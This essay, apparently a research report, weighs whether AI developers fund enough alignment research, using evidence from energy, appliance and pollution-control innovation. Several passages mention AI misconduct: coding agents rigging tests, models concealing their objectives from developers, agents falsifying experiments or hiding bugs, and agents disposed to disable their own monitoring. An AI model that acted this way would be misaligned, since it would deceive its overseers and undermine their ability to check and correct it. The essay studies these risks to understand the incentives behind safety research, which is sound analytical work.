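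Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, safety between interacting systems, and safety by design to progress slowly without outside funding. All three areas had few papers or none, and the researchers did not expect companies' incentives to improve much. Each area seems hard to sell. A model organism, such as a model deliberately made deceptive in a laboratory, may teach researchers a lot, but it does not improve this year's product. When two companies' agents interact badly, neither company's customer can fix the problem alone. A system that is safe by design might require a developer to abandon methods in which it has invested heavily.

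Control was not in this group, although it had no papers in the 2024 count. By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were running large monitoring systems on their own agents. Anthropic's system checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家. A developer can run a monitor without doing much research on better ones, but these systems are what one would expect if the incentive to work on control had grown. The 2024 count is therefore best read as a record of a time when agents did far less of the companies' own work.

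### What customers pay for

Training on human feedback shows how alignment research can pay for itself. People compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but as Delaney and colleagues note, it also makes models more helpful. It also reduces offensive answers, which protects the developer's reputation. A company that cared only about sales would still want to do much of this research.

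The same is true of research that makes a model follow instructions more closely or make fewer mistakes. If a model invents a clause in a contract, the law firm using it has to pay someone to find and correct the error, and can switch to a rival model that makes the mistake less often. Both the law firm and the developer can put a rough value on the improvement.

Cheating is harder for the market to correct because customers have to discover it. If a coding agent rigs its tests, the code seems to work until someone uses it. Customers who check carefully will pay more for an honest agent, but those who look only at the test results may prefer one that cheats. Developers therefore have more reason to remove the cheating that customers find than to look for the rest. As agents take on work that customers cannot easily check, customers may want honesty more but be less able to recognise it.

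Even developers can have trouble recognising when a model is concealing its objectives. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers without access to a model's training are even less able to detect concealment. Research on detecting it therefore has a weaker market than research on errors that customers can see, even where the concealment would eventually hurt them.

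Customers have even less reason to pay for research on failures that appear only in stronger systems. An agent disposed to disable its own monitoring causes no trouble while it lacks the ability to do so. The developer might still study the problem now because it expects to sell a stronger agent later. But it would have to pay now, and the later benefit depends on whether it is still in business, the method still works, and competitors have not copied it for free. If the failure would mainly harm outsiders, later customers would not pay much for the research either.

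### Who pays in Tsoy's model

Even where alignment research has a market, the developer may leave some of it to its customers. In Tsoy's model, the developer first chooses how much safety training to give its chatbot. Each firm that wants to use the chatbot then bargains with the developer over the access fee and decides whether to add safety training of its own. After that, the firms compete for consumers. In the main version, only the firms lose money when the chatbot makes a mistake, so the developer gains from safety only through the fee.

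Training data from the provider helps every firm, but a firm's own data suits its work better. Tsoy assumes that *n* training examples from the provider are worth *n*^ρ of a firm's own examples, with ρ between 0 and 1. If *x* is the total from both sources, measured in the firm's own examples, the cost of accidents is proportional to 1/*x*^β. With a higher β, extra training reduces this cost faster.

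As an illustration, suppose ten travel agencies use the same chatbot, with ρ at one half and β at 1. Each agency's accidents cost it $1 million divided by *x*, and preparing an example from its own records costs $100. Each agency wants the equivalent of 100 of its own examples, because one more would save it slightly less than $100. The provider can prepare an example for $10, but 625 of its examples are worth 25 of an agency's own. If the provider charges a subscription that captures half of what its examples save the agencies, it prepares 625, and each agency adds 75 of its own.

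Going from 625 to 2,500 examples would cost the provider $18,750 and save the ten agencies $25,000 in total. But the provider would receive only half of the saving, $12,500, so it doesn't do the extra work. Together the agencies would be willing to cover the cost, but each bargains separately, which causes the underinvestment that Tsoy finds.

Competition between the agencies, by contrast, raises their own spending on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Because part of its gain is their loss, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each unit of text.

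Suppose new lawsuits double what accidents cost the agencies in this model. Each agency now wants 141 examples instead of 100, so the elasticity of safety training with respect to the cost of accidents is about 0.5. All of the increase comes from the agencies, which now add 116 examples each. The provider still supplies 625, because each of its examples saves the agencies as much data preparation as before. A study of induced innovation that measured only the provider's budget would therefore find no response.

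If the provider has enough customers, however, it may do so much training that the firms add none of their own, because its training helps all of them. Any further reduction in accidents then has to come from the provider. With the same values of ρ and β, a one percent rise in the cost of accidents increases its training by about 0.67 percent. The largest AI developers sell to many more than ten firms, so this case may describe them better. But their customers include hospitals, banks and software companies, and general training may do little for any one customer's specific problems.

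Safety rules have similarly uneven effects. If a regulator required the chatbot's provider to prepare 2,500 examples, each agency would cut its own contribution from 75 to 50. Accidents would be just as common, but preventing them would cost less overall. The rule would have to require more than 10,000 examples to make the chatbot any safer. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for either the provider or the firms can make the whole business unprofitable if it is too strict. A subsidy avoids this problem, but someone has to pay for it.

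Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk because the model depends on errors that become rarer in a predictable way as developers add training data. Bad advice about cancelling a booking fits this description. It happens often, each case does limited harm, and developers can collect examples of it. They cannot collect thousands of examples of AI systems causing disasters. The main analysis also excludes direct harm to consumers from its measure of welfare and assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful. The model is a good description of the alignment research that customers want, but not of a developer's decision about whether to study rare, severe failures.

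### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that sells shares has to tell investors what might reduce its profits, and Anthropic did so in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The cover presents the company's unusual legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

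In the budget model, directors who take this duty seriously would act as if the company bore a larger share of the harm. The voting rules give them some room to do so. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside stockholders would therefore find it hard to force cuts to alignment research. But this structure sets no minimum budget for the research, and the founders and trustees may disagree about how much is enough.

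The risk warnings take up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan. Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, that misaligned systems could act harmfully on a large scale without human intervention, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. These warnings are weak evidence of what the company will spend, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors. They show, however, that Anthropic sees alignment failures as a possible cost to its business. If the damage were too large for insurers to cover, though, much of it would probably fall on people whom the company could never fully compensate.

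A reputation for caution can also lose sales. Anthropic warns that customers could delay or cancel purchases because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of Claude. The dispute is about who may use a model and for what, so it is not direct evidence about demand for alignment research, but it suggests that a developer cannot assume every safety commitment will help it sell.

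In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did the same, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. A firm in the race models would behave this way.

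Alignment research at a company like Anthropic appears to compete with other work mainly for chips and skilled staff, rather than for money. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, but it would still need more compute. A grant might therefore do little for alignment research there unless it paid for compute or staff that the company could not otherwise get.

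Anthropic has one reason to pay for alignment research that does not depend on its customers. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that misaligned behavior inside the company could undermine its research, including safety research, or introduce weaknesses into future models. An agent that falsifies an experiment or hides a bug now wastes Anthropic's computing power and misleads its staff. As AI does more of the work, more of the harm from such failures falls on the company, so its private reason to prevent them grows even without new laws or lawsuits. That reason is weaker for failures that mainly harm outsiders.

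## Energy prices and the patents that followed

There is no estimate yet of how the AI industry's alignment spending responds to the cost of failure, but there is a long record of a similar response in energy. American energy prices rose sharply in the 1970s, peaked in 1981 and then fell, and economists have compared them with patents from the same period. Most of their studies find that higher energy prices lead to more research on saving energy or replacing fossil fuels. The studies differ on the size of the response and on which inventions it includes, and both differences matter for AI.

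### Popp's energy patents

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how innovation in 11 technologies responded to energy prices. The technologies include new ways to supply energy, such as solar panels, fuel cells and liquid fuel made from coal, and ways to save it, such as heat pumps and devices that reuse waste heat from factories.

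According to Popp's 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 104 in 1974 and 367 in 1977. Applications then fell to 208 in 1981, although energy prices were still rising, and to 26 by 1990. If price were the only influence, solar patenting should have kept growing until 1981.

Popp's explanation is that inventors had already made the easiest discoveries, so further research yielded less. To test this, Popp used patent citations to measure how useful existing knowledge was to inventors in each field and year. If later solar patents cite those from 1975 unusually often, for example, the 1975 patents were probably useful to later inventors. Raw citation counts would be misleading because older patents have had more time to be cited and computerised searches made citing easier. Popp therefore estimated the probability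 that one patent would cite another, adjusting for age, changes in citing habits and differences between fields. In most fields this probability fell over time, which suggests that each new patent was less useful to later inventors.

In the published study, Popp combined these estimates into a knowledge stock for each field, in which a patent counts for more if later inventors were more likely to cite it. He then estimated how each field's share of all American patent applications depended on energy prices and on this stock. The long-run elasticity with respect to energy prices was 0.354, so a lasting 10 percent rise in prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5 percent. A better knowledge stock also increased patenting.

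The response takes time because, in the model, inventors predict future prices from past ones. Each year's price counts 83 percent as much as the next year's. About 17 percent of the full response therefore comes in the year of the price rise, just over half within four years and 85 percent within ten. These weights imply a median delay of 3.7 years and a mean of about 4.8, although Popp's own summary swaps the two labels.

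Leaving out the knowledge stock can hide the response to energy prices altogether. The 1999 draft shows this most clearly for energy-saving technologies, though its estimates differ from the published ones. With the citation measure included, the elasticities for current and previous-year prices add up to about 1.07. With no control for the state of knowledge, they add up to 0.11. When Popp replaced the citation measure with a steady time trend, the sum became negative, which would imply that higher prices reduced energy-saving innovation. Research was most intense when prices were high, so the easy discoveries ran out fastest at those times. Ignoring this makes the resulting slowdown look like an effect of high prices.

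A study of alignment could make the same mistake. Suppose a new liability rule doubles the reward for detecting deception in AI systems, but researchers have already tried the obvious methods. The number of new methods might hardly change, even though the rule made firms try harder. Conversely, if a new model made deception easier to study just as the rule took effect, the number could rise even if the rule had little effect on firms' efforts.

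Some of the first wave of patents may not have required much new research. Patents on new ways of supplying energy responded to the current year's price and then fell back. Popp suggests that inventors already knew how to build many of these devices and took them "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. After a costly AI failure, a developer could likewise introduce a safeguard that its researchers had tested years before. The safeguard would help, but its introduction would be little evidence of how quickly the firm could solve a problem nobody had worked on.

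Invention is the smaller part of how people respond to a price. In related work on 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp found that about a third of the change in energy use after a price change came from new technology, and the rest came from using existing methods differently. Still, the median patent eventually saved these industries $14.5 million in energy, while they spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent.

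The 1999 draft also estimates that the federal government had to spend over $100 million more on energy research to bring about one additional private patent, compared with an average research cost of about $1 million per patent. Popp treats this result cautiously because federal funding shifted after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, from large projects meant to reach the market to long-term, high-risk research. The results of such research may not show up in private patents for many years.

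### Air conditioners and water heaters

A patent doesn't show that an invention ever went on sale. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, instead studied products on the market, collecting the features and prices of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogues going back to 1958.

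From these they estimated, for each year, how much more it cost manufacturers to make a model that used less energy. Appliances can improve in three ways. Manufacturers may learn to make every model both cheaper and more efficient, which raises the overall rate of innovation. They may learn to save energy at a smaller extra cost, which changes the direction of innovation. Or they may offer more of the efficient models they already knew how to make.

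Energy prices had no clear effect on the overall rate of innovation. They did affect its direction for air conditioners, where a 10 percent rise in energy prices cut the extra cost of saving energy by about 10 percent. The researchers found no such effect for water heaters. Energy prices also changed which models manufacturers offered. The table shows how much of the total improvement since 1973 each influence explains. The figures end in 1988 for central air conditioners and in 1993 for the other products.

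| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in energy efficiency | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | not estimated | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares do not add up to 100 percent because the influences interact. Factors other than prices and standards produced the largest part of the gain for both kinds of air conditioner. Some of that part may reflect government research or general progress in engineering. A developer's models could similarly become better aligned for reasons unrelated to what failures cost it, so an improvement after a new law is weak evidence that the law worked.

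If higher liability affected AI research the way energy prices affected air conditioners, it would make alignment cheaper to achieve without speeding up AI research as a whole, which is roughly what supporters of liability would want. But a firm would also look safer if it merely sold more of its existing cautious models, so a researcher would have to examine the underlying methods to tell whether alignment had become cheaper.

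The most useful result for AI is that the efficiency of room air conditioners on sale showed no measurable response to energy prices until they carried energy labels. American law required these labels from around 1980, and they showed a product's energy efficiency and estimated yearly running cost. After that the response was strong, and about as large as economic theory predicted. Water heaters, which had to carry the same kind of label, showed a weaker version of the pattern. Central air conditioners had no labels during the period studied, and their response to prices changed little around 1981, which makes it less likely that something other than the labels caused the shift. However, they had responded strongly all along, and Newell and colleagues speculate that people consider running costs more carefully when they buy something so expensive.

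### Clean and dirty cars

Popp's study compares national patent totals with national prices, so a recession that affected both could distort the result. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem by using data on individual firms. It covers 3,423 holders of car patents, of which 2,427 were companies and the rest individuals. To exclude trivial inventions, it counts only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States. This left 6,419 clean patents (on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) and 18,652 dirty ones (on internal combustion engines) from 1978 to 2005.

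Each firm also faced its own fuel price. General Motors depends more on American drivers than Toyota does, so an increase in American fuel tax should affect its research more. The researchers used each firm's earlier patents to estimate how much each country mattered to it, then used those estimates as weights to average fuel prices across countries. They could then compare firms in the same year, when all faced the same world economy.

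Firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Firms that had already patented many clean inventions tended to produce more of them, and the same was true of dirty inventions. Firms were also more likely to work on clean technology if their inventors lived in countries where other firms worked on it. These patterns support the idea that the profit ratio depends on past knowledge. If they hold for AI, a liability rule would increase alignment research most at developers that already have strong alignment teams.

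However, the fall in dirty patents is a poor guide to AI, because alignment does not replace capability the way an electric car replaces a petrol car. Alignment is more like "grey" innovation, which makes petrol engines burn less fuel.

The evidence on grey innovation is less encouraging. *Green Innovation* (Hémous 2024), lecture slides by one of the study's authors, reports an elasticity of grey patents with respect to fuel prices of less than 0.3, which was not statistically significant. The elasticity for purely dirty patents was about −0.8. Expensive fuel makes efficient engines more valuable to people who buy petrol cars, but it also reduces the number of people who buy such cars. Higher liability could likewise make safer AI models more valuable while shrinking the market for the most capable ones. That market should shrink less than the one for petrol cars did, because customers who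 want a highly capable model have no close equivalent of the electric car to switch to.

In an American study, *Fueling the Innovative Process*, Crabb and Johnson (2007) found a stronger response. They applied a version of Popp's method to monthly data from the 1980s and 1990s, and estimated that a $5-a-barrel rise in the cost of domestic oil would immediately increase patents on energy-efficient car technology by 9 percent. Since $5 is about 16 percent of the average price in their data, the implied elasticity is a little over 0.5.

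This supports Popp's general finding, but it is a rougher check on Aghion and colleagues' results than it first appears. Crabb and Johnson counted every American patent in the main class for internal combustion engines as energy-efficient, whereas Aghion and colleagues counted most such patents as dirty. The two studies found opposite responses in overlapping sets of inventions. Crabb and Johnson's model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in patenting. Its knowledge stock had a negative effect, whereas Popp's had a positive one. Crabb and Johnson suggest this is because car engineers were running out of ideas or existing patents blocked new work.

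The level of fossil fuel prices may explain part of the disagreement. *The Determinants of Invention in Electricity Generation Technologies* (Lanzi, Haščič and Johnstone, 2012) covers 11 developed countries from 1978 to 2008. As fossil fuel prices rose, patents on more efficient fossil fuel plants increased at first and then declined, while renewable energy patents kept increasing. Nuclear patents did not respond. Firms seem to improve their existing products when prices are moderate and replace them when prices are high. If AI developers behave similarly, moderate liability would mostly produce better safeguards for existing designs. Only a much larger cost would make it worthwhile to develop a different kind of system that was easier to control.

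### When the price falls

If high energy prices encourage research, a fall in prices should discourage it. Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous examined the American shale gas boom, which made natural gas much cheaper from the late 2000s. Gas replaced coal in many power stations, which reduced carbon emissions in the short run. But it also made wind and solar power less competitive, and clean patenting fell relative to fossil fuel patenting. In their model, this shift away from clean research can delay the move to clean energy or permanently prevent it.

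The timing alone does not prove that cheap gas was responsible, since government policy and other energy prices were also changing. Sterlacchini (2018), for example, links a decline in energy patents to the steep drop in oil prices, using data on 19 developed countries. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) provides better evidence for the general mechanism, using differences in natural gas prices to estimate how individual inventors respond. Dugoua and Gerarden calculate that raising the gas price by the estimated social cost of its carbon emissions would increase clean patenting by about a third.

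Anything that lowers the cost of failures to a developer, such as a cap on damages or a few years without a serious accident, should therefore reduce its alignment research. Shale gas also shows that a real improvement can weaken the incentive to develop a better one, and a good monitoring system might do this in AI. If it blocks most of an agent's harmful actions, the developer gains less from training an agent that would never attempt them, although such an agent would still be safer if the monitor failed.

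### How misalignment differs from an energy bill

Anyone who buys energy can see its price, but the history of appliance labels suggests that a visible price was not always enough to make manufacturers respond. Makers of room air conditioners began to respond to electricity prices only after labels showed the yearly cost of running each model. The cost of misalignment is much harder to see, because customers cannot count the mistakes that an agent hides, and harm to outsiders may not appear in anyone's accounts until somebody sues.

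Common errors, such as invented facts and broken code, impose a cost almost as steady as an energy bill, but the cost of severe failures is less steady. Suppose developers formed expectations about the cost of failure the way Popp's inventors formed theirs about energy prices. If that cost doubled for one year after a scandal and then returned to normal, research would rise by roughly 5 percent, and half of that increase would be gone within four years. A permanent doubling would eventually raise research by 28 percent.

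Energy buyers also pay for the energy they use, whereas AI customers bear only part of the harm from misalignment. Some customers may be willing to pay more to protect others. In a study of 8,562 car industry firms between 1998 and 2012, Aghion and co-authors found that firms exposed to stronger environmental attitudes were more likely to patent clean inventions, especially where competition was intense. They estimate that realistic increases in environmental concern and competition could together have as much effect as a major rise in fuel prices. But drivers know that cars pollute and can recognise an electric one. AI customers would need a similarly simple way to recognise a model that is less likely to harm strangers.

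Monitoring can turn part of the danger into a regular expense. OpenAI, for example, pays continuously for the compute its monitoring system uses, and can see how much this adds to its costs. Research that made its agents reliable enough to need less monitoring would save it money, much as a more efficient boiler lowers a gas bill. However, this incentive lasts only while the company keeps monitoring, and it could save the same money immediately by monitoring less.

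### If a firm's share of the harm doubled

Popp's elasticity suggests roughly what doubling a developer's private share of harm might achieve. The table applies it to the firm in the budget model that bears 10 percent of the harm. It assumes that this share doubles permanently to 20 percent and that the firm's spending responds to the increase as energy patents responded to energy prices.

| | Alignment spending | Remaining probability of failure |
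|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $92 million | 2% |
| First year | $96 million | 1.9% |
| After five years | $106 million | 1.7% |
| Full response | $117 million | 1.6% |
| Firm in the budget model | $161 million | 1% |

Even the full response is about a third of what the budget model predicts. The expected harm to everyone falls from $1 billion to about $775 million, compared with $500 million in the model.

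Popp's figure may be too low for this firm, which bears little of the harm. Energy users already pay the whole price of their fuel, and in the budget model the percentage response shrinks as a firm's share of the harm grows. But the firm may also not respond at all, because if its share doubled from 1 to 2 percent, it would still be below the 4 percent at which research becomes worth funding.

Estimates from other industries differ widely. Doubling the share would at least quadruple alignment spending if that spending responded as automation patents did to wages, but would raise it by only 11 percent if it responded as pollution-control research did to the cost of pollution control. The response in energy falls between these, and no evidence yet shows which of these cases AI most resembles.

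The delay may be a bigger problem than the size of the response. Part of the delay should be shorter in AI, because a developer can change its training methods much faster than appliance makers could redesign and retool a product line, which could take three years or more. But the delay in Popp's model comes from inventors waiting to see whether a price change will last, and developers could be just as slow to trust a new liability rule that courts might overturn. Half of the response in energy took almost four years, whereas Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. A developer that waited for several years of lawsuits before changing its budget would be building very different systems by then.

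## How pollution rules changed what firms invented

A power station saves money by burning less coal, but removing sulphur dioxide from its smoke only adds to its costs. The benefit goes mostly to other people, because the gas causes acid rain and irritates the eyes, nose and throat. Alignment research on failures that harm outsiders therefore resembles pollution control more than energy saving. Governments created nearly all the demand for pollution control through several kinds of rule, and the kind of rule affected what firms invented.

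### Scrubbers before and after national limits

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a furnace's exhaust gas by passing the gas through a material that absorbs it, usually wet limestone. London power stations used scrubbers as early as 1926, but in 1971 American power plants had only three in commercial operation. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, traced the technology's development in the United States using patents, government budgets, conference papers, plant records and interviews. Public research spending began in 1955, but inventors filed at most four relevant patents a year before 1970. In 1970 Congress required national air quality standards for sulphur dioxide, and after that inventors filed at least 76 a year.

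In a statistical comparison, new and expected rules explained 64 percent of the variation in patents in a carefully screened dataset and 39 percent in a broader one. Public research spending explained only 4 percent in the broader dataset. The comparison is somewhat biased toward rules, because the researchers chose the years in which inventors were likely to be responding to one. Patents can also miss what public research contributed. A government-funded test facility at the Shawnee power plant in the 1970s was key to the scrubbers now used around the world. Public money helped engineers develop scrubbers, but few companies tried to sell them until power plants had to buy them. In the 1970s the number of American scrubber suppliers rose from one to sixteen.

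The strictness of the rules affected which technology these inventors worked on. Cleaning coal before burning it removes less than 30 percent of the sulphur, which was enough for some plants under the early rules. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to require new plants to remove 70 to 90 percent. Patents on coal cleaning then fell steeply, and researchers turned to dry scrubbers, which remove 80 to 90 percent and cost less than wet ones. Similarly, an AI developer might meet a weak limit on harmful actions by adding a simple filter to its existing model, while a strict limit would give it a reason to look for a better training method.

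Scrubbers also improved because plants used them, which provided experience that laboratory grants alone could not have produced. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that crews sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Taylor and colleagues studied 88 plants and found that each doubling of the total power generated with scrubbers cut the scrubbers' operating costs by 17 percent. The cost of building a scrubber halved over about twenty years.

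### From required scrubbers to tradable permits

Rules that followed the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments required most new coal plants to install a scrubber that removed 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. In 1990 Congress replaced this requirement with a market. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted, and they could sell unused permits.

Suppose a plant would emit 10,000 tons a year without a scrubber. A 90 percent scrubber leaves 1,000 tons and a 95 percent scrubber leaves 500. Under the old rule, the plant gained nothing by removing the extra 500 tons. If permits cost $100 a ton, removing them saves it $50,000 a year. Under either policy, a scrubber that is cheaper to run saves the plant money.

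The number of scrubber patents fell, although economists had expected the permit market to increase innovation. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, therefore looked at what the inventions did as well as how many there were. Popp combined patent counts with records of 180 scrubbers, and estimated how the technical knowledge available when a plant installed its scrubber affected the scrubber's performance and cost.

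| | Under the 90 percent rule | After the 1990 law |
|---|---|---|
| New scrubbers that removed exactly 90% | 44% | 12% |
| New scrubbers that removed 95% or more | 17% | 73% |
| Effect of a year's new patents on removal | almost none | about 1.6 percentage points |

Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run. Four years after it was granted, the average patent saved a plant about $4,000 a year, out of operating costs of about $3 million. Patents from the 1990s also cut costs, but they helped scrubbers remove more sulfur dioxide as well. Under the old rule, engineers had worked on meeting the 90 percent removal requirement more cheaply because that was the only improvement that was profitable.

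Taylor and colleagues give the permit market less credit. The best scrubbers could already remove 95 percent of the gas by 1989, and most of the improvement in cost and performance came before the 1990 law. Popp looked at the scrubbers that plants bought, while Taylor and colleagues looked at the best that engineers could build. A plant had little reason to buy a 95 percent scrubber until removing the extra 5 percent was worth something. Some of the effect that Popp attributes to new inventions may therefore come from plants buying designs that already existed. Popp's measure of 1990s knowledge also starts at zero in 1990 and grows, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes over those years.

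The permit market also reduced the need for scrubbers. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to transport, and Popp cites an estimate that 55 percent of the reductions in 1995 came from switching fuels. Permit prices fell to around $100 a ton, compared with early forecasts of $250 to $350. Inventors had worked on dry scrubbers in the 1980s because they expected stricter limits, but the law ended hopes of a large market for them.

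Whether this was a loss depends on how widely an invention spreads. Taylor and colleagues prefer a standard that every plant must meet, because under permit trading a plant with high costs can buy permits instead of looking for a better method. Popp is less concerned, since a few firms working on the most promising ideas can be enough if others can copy what they invent. Alignment methods often spread easily through published papers, which favours Popp's view, but developers have less reason to publish a method that gives them an advantage under the rules.

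### Cars and the 90 percent target

A technology-forcing rule requires a result that existing technology cannot deliver. The best-known example, the American car emissions law of 1970, required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, an industry history, lawmakers knew the necessary technology did not exist. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

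The law set limits in grams per mile and let carmakers choose how to meet them. Carmakers first tried to adjust their existing engines. Honda and Chrysler developed cleaner engines for the 1975 limits, while other companies turned to the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Ford and General Motors backed different converter designs. Resilience reports that converters became more practical once Engelhard, a catalyst supplier, found that they would last if cars used unleaded petrol. The EPA then ordered filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from January 1975.

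The carmakers did not meet the original deadlines. The law let the EPA suspend the limits for one year, and a federal court ordered the agency to grant an extension. In 1973 the EPA set weaker interim limits for 1975 cars. Time reported that the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" even by these, and that Henry Ford II promised to seek ways to soften both the interim and the final limits. In 1977 Congress postponed the 90 percent cuts to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. But the interim limits were strict enough that carmakers installed the first converters in American cars in 1975, and a more advanced type followed around 1980.

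Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, examined 2,098 patents on car emission control that firms filed between 1970 and 1998. They measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of the devices each car needed, which reached about $746 by the 1980s. Firms filed more patents in response to higher costs in two periods, 1970 to 1973 and 1990 to 1993, when Congress passed the two most demanding laws. The response was stronger in the first period, when the required emission cuts were larger. It turned weakly negative between 1978 and 1981, after Congress granted the delay. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded.

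This evidence depends on how the researchers divide up the years. In a companion study, *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) estimated a single average effect for the whole period and found no significant link between compliance costs and emission patents. They attribute this to the 1980s, when device costs stayed high but the government demanded nothing new. This is plausible, because a firm with a working converter has little reason to invent another until the limit changes. However, patents on car safety also rose in the 1970s and 1990s and dipped in the 1980s, so some of the pattern may reflect the car industry as a whole.

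### Why airbags took longer

The same carmakers faced a second technology-forcing rule in 1970, when a federal safety agency ordered them to protect front-seat passengers automatically in a crash by July 1973. In practice, this meant airbags. General Motors ordered 100,000 sets of airbag sensors but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, and then gave up. In 1988 Chrysler became the first carmaker to make airbags standard across its whole domestic range.

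David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the difference to who could grant a delay. As Lee, Hounshell and Veloso summarise their argument, the EPA needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines, while the safety agency could postpone its own. Carmakers therefore had more to gain by lobbying the safety agency. The EPA could suspend its limits for a year, but that was too short for carmakers to abandon their research.

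Lee and colleagues think this explanation leaves out the technology itself, because putting a system into a car is only the start of making it work well. They also found that airbag patents rose with the cost of complying with safety rules, so the rule seems to have encouraged research even though drivers waited years for the result. They dispute the earlier conclusion that airbags returned mainly because customers had become willing to pay for safety. Both explanations could be true, since the rule may have produced the early designs and customer demand may have brought them into use. An alignment rule could similarly lead to useful papers and prototypes that developers don't adopt until customers or courts give them another reason to.

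### Europe's carbon market

The scrubber and car studies compare periods before and after a new rule, so anything else that changed at the same time could affect the results. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, allows a better comparison. It requires power stations and factories above a certain capacity to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so two similar companies can face different rules because one has a slightly larger boiler.

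Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used this threshold to match regulated companies with similar unregulated ones and compared their patents. They estimated that the carbon market increased regulated companies' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent. Patents on other technologies did not fall, so the extra research does not seem to have displaced other work.

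Nevertheless, the market increased Europe's total low-carbon patenting by only about 1 percent. The two figures imply that regulated companies produced only about a tenth of the region's low-carbon patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that the market had led other companies to patent more. A cement factory can save permits by using a better kiln, but it may never have designed one. Permits were also cheap for much of the early period, which gave the factory and its suppliers little reason to invest.

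The companies that train the most capable AI models also do much of the research on aligning them, so a rule that covered these companies would reach a larger share of the relevant inventors than the carbon market does. A rule for the hospitals and banks that use the models would work more like the carbon market, affecting alignment research mainly by changing what these customers demanded from developers.

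### Can a rule pay for itself?

Michael Porter, a business scholar, argued in the 1990s that strict, well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to inventions that cover the whole cost of complying. Porter and Claas van der Linde reasoned that firms often overlook ways to save money, and that a rule makes them look for those savings. They added that if other countries later adopt similar rules, the firms that complied first will have an advantage abroad.

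Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney disagreed. Several studies had found that environmental rules did little harm to the competitiveness of American industry, but they did not think this showed that the rules had paid for themselves. Compliance was a small part of most firms' total costs, and foreign competitors faced fairly similar rules. It is also hard to explain why firms trying to maximise profit would regularly miss large savings.

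The weaker claim in this dispute is that some environmental rules stimulate innovation. The stronger claim is that the innovation makes regulated firms better off than they would have been without the rule. Scrubber patents support only the weaker claim. Popp estimates that a typical pre-1990 patent saved the power industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, compared with about $1.5 million of research per patent. This was a good return, but the industry saved the money on equipment it would not have bought without a rule.

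The wider evidence is mixed even on the weaker claim. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found a link between compliance costs and research spending, but not between compliance costs and patents. Taylor and colleagues object that the paper counted only inventions by the regulated industries, although specialist suppliers do much of the inventing. Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody found that patents followed pollution control spending about two years later, but Taylor and colleagues found that that study's patent categories missed almost 94 percent of the sulphur dioxide patents they had identified. These problems are a reason to trust the studies of single technologies more than the broad comparisons.

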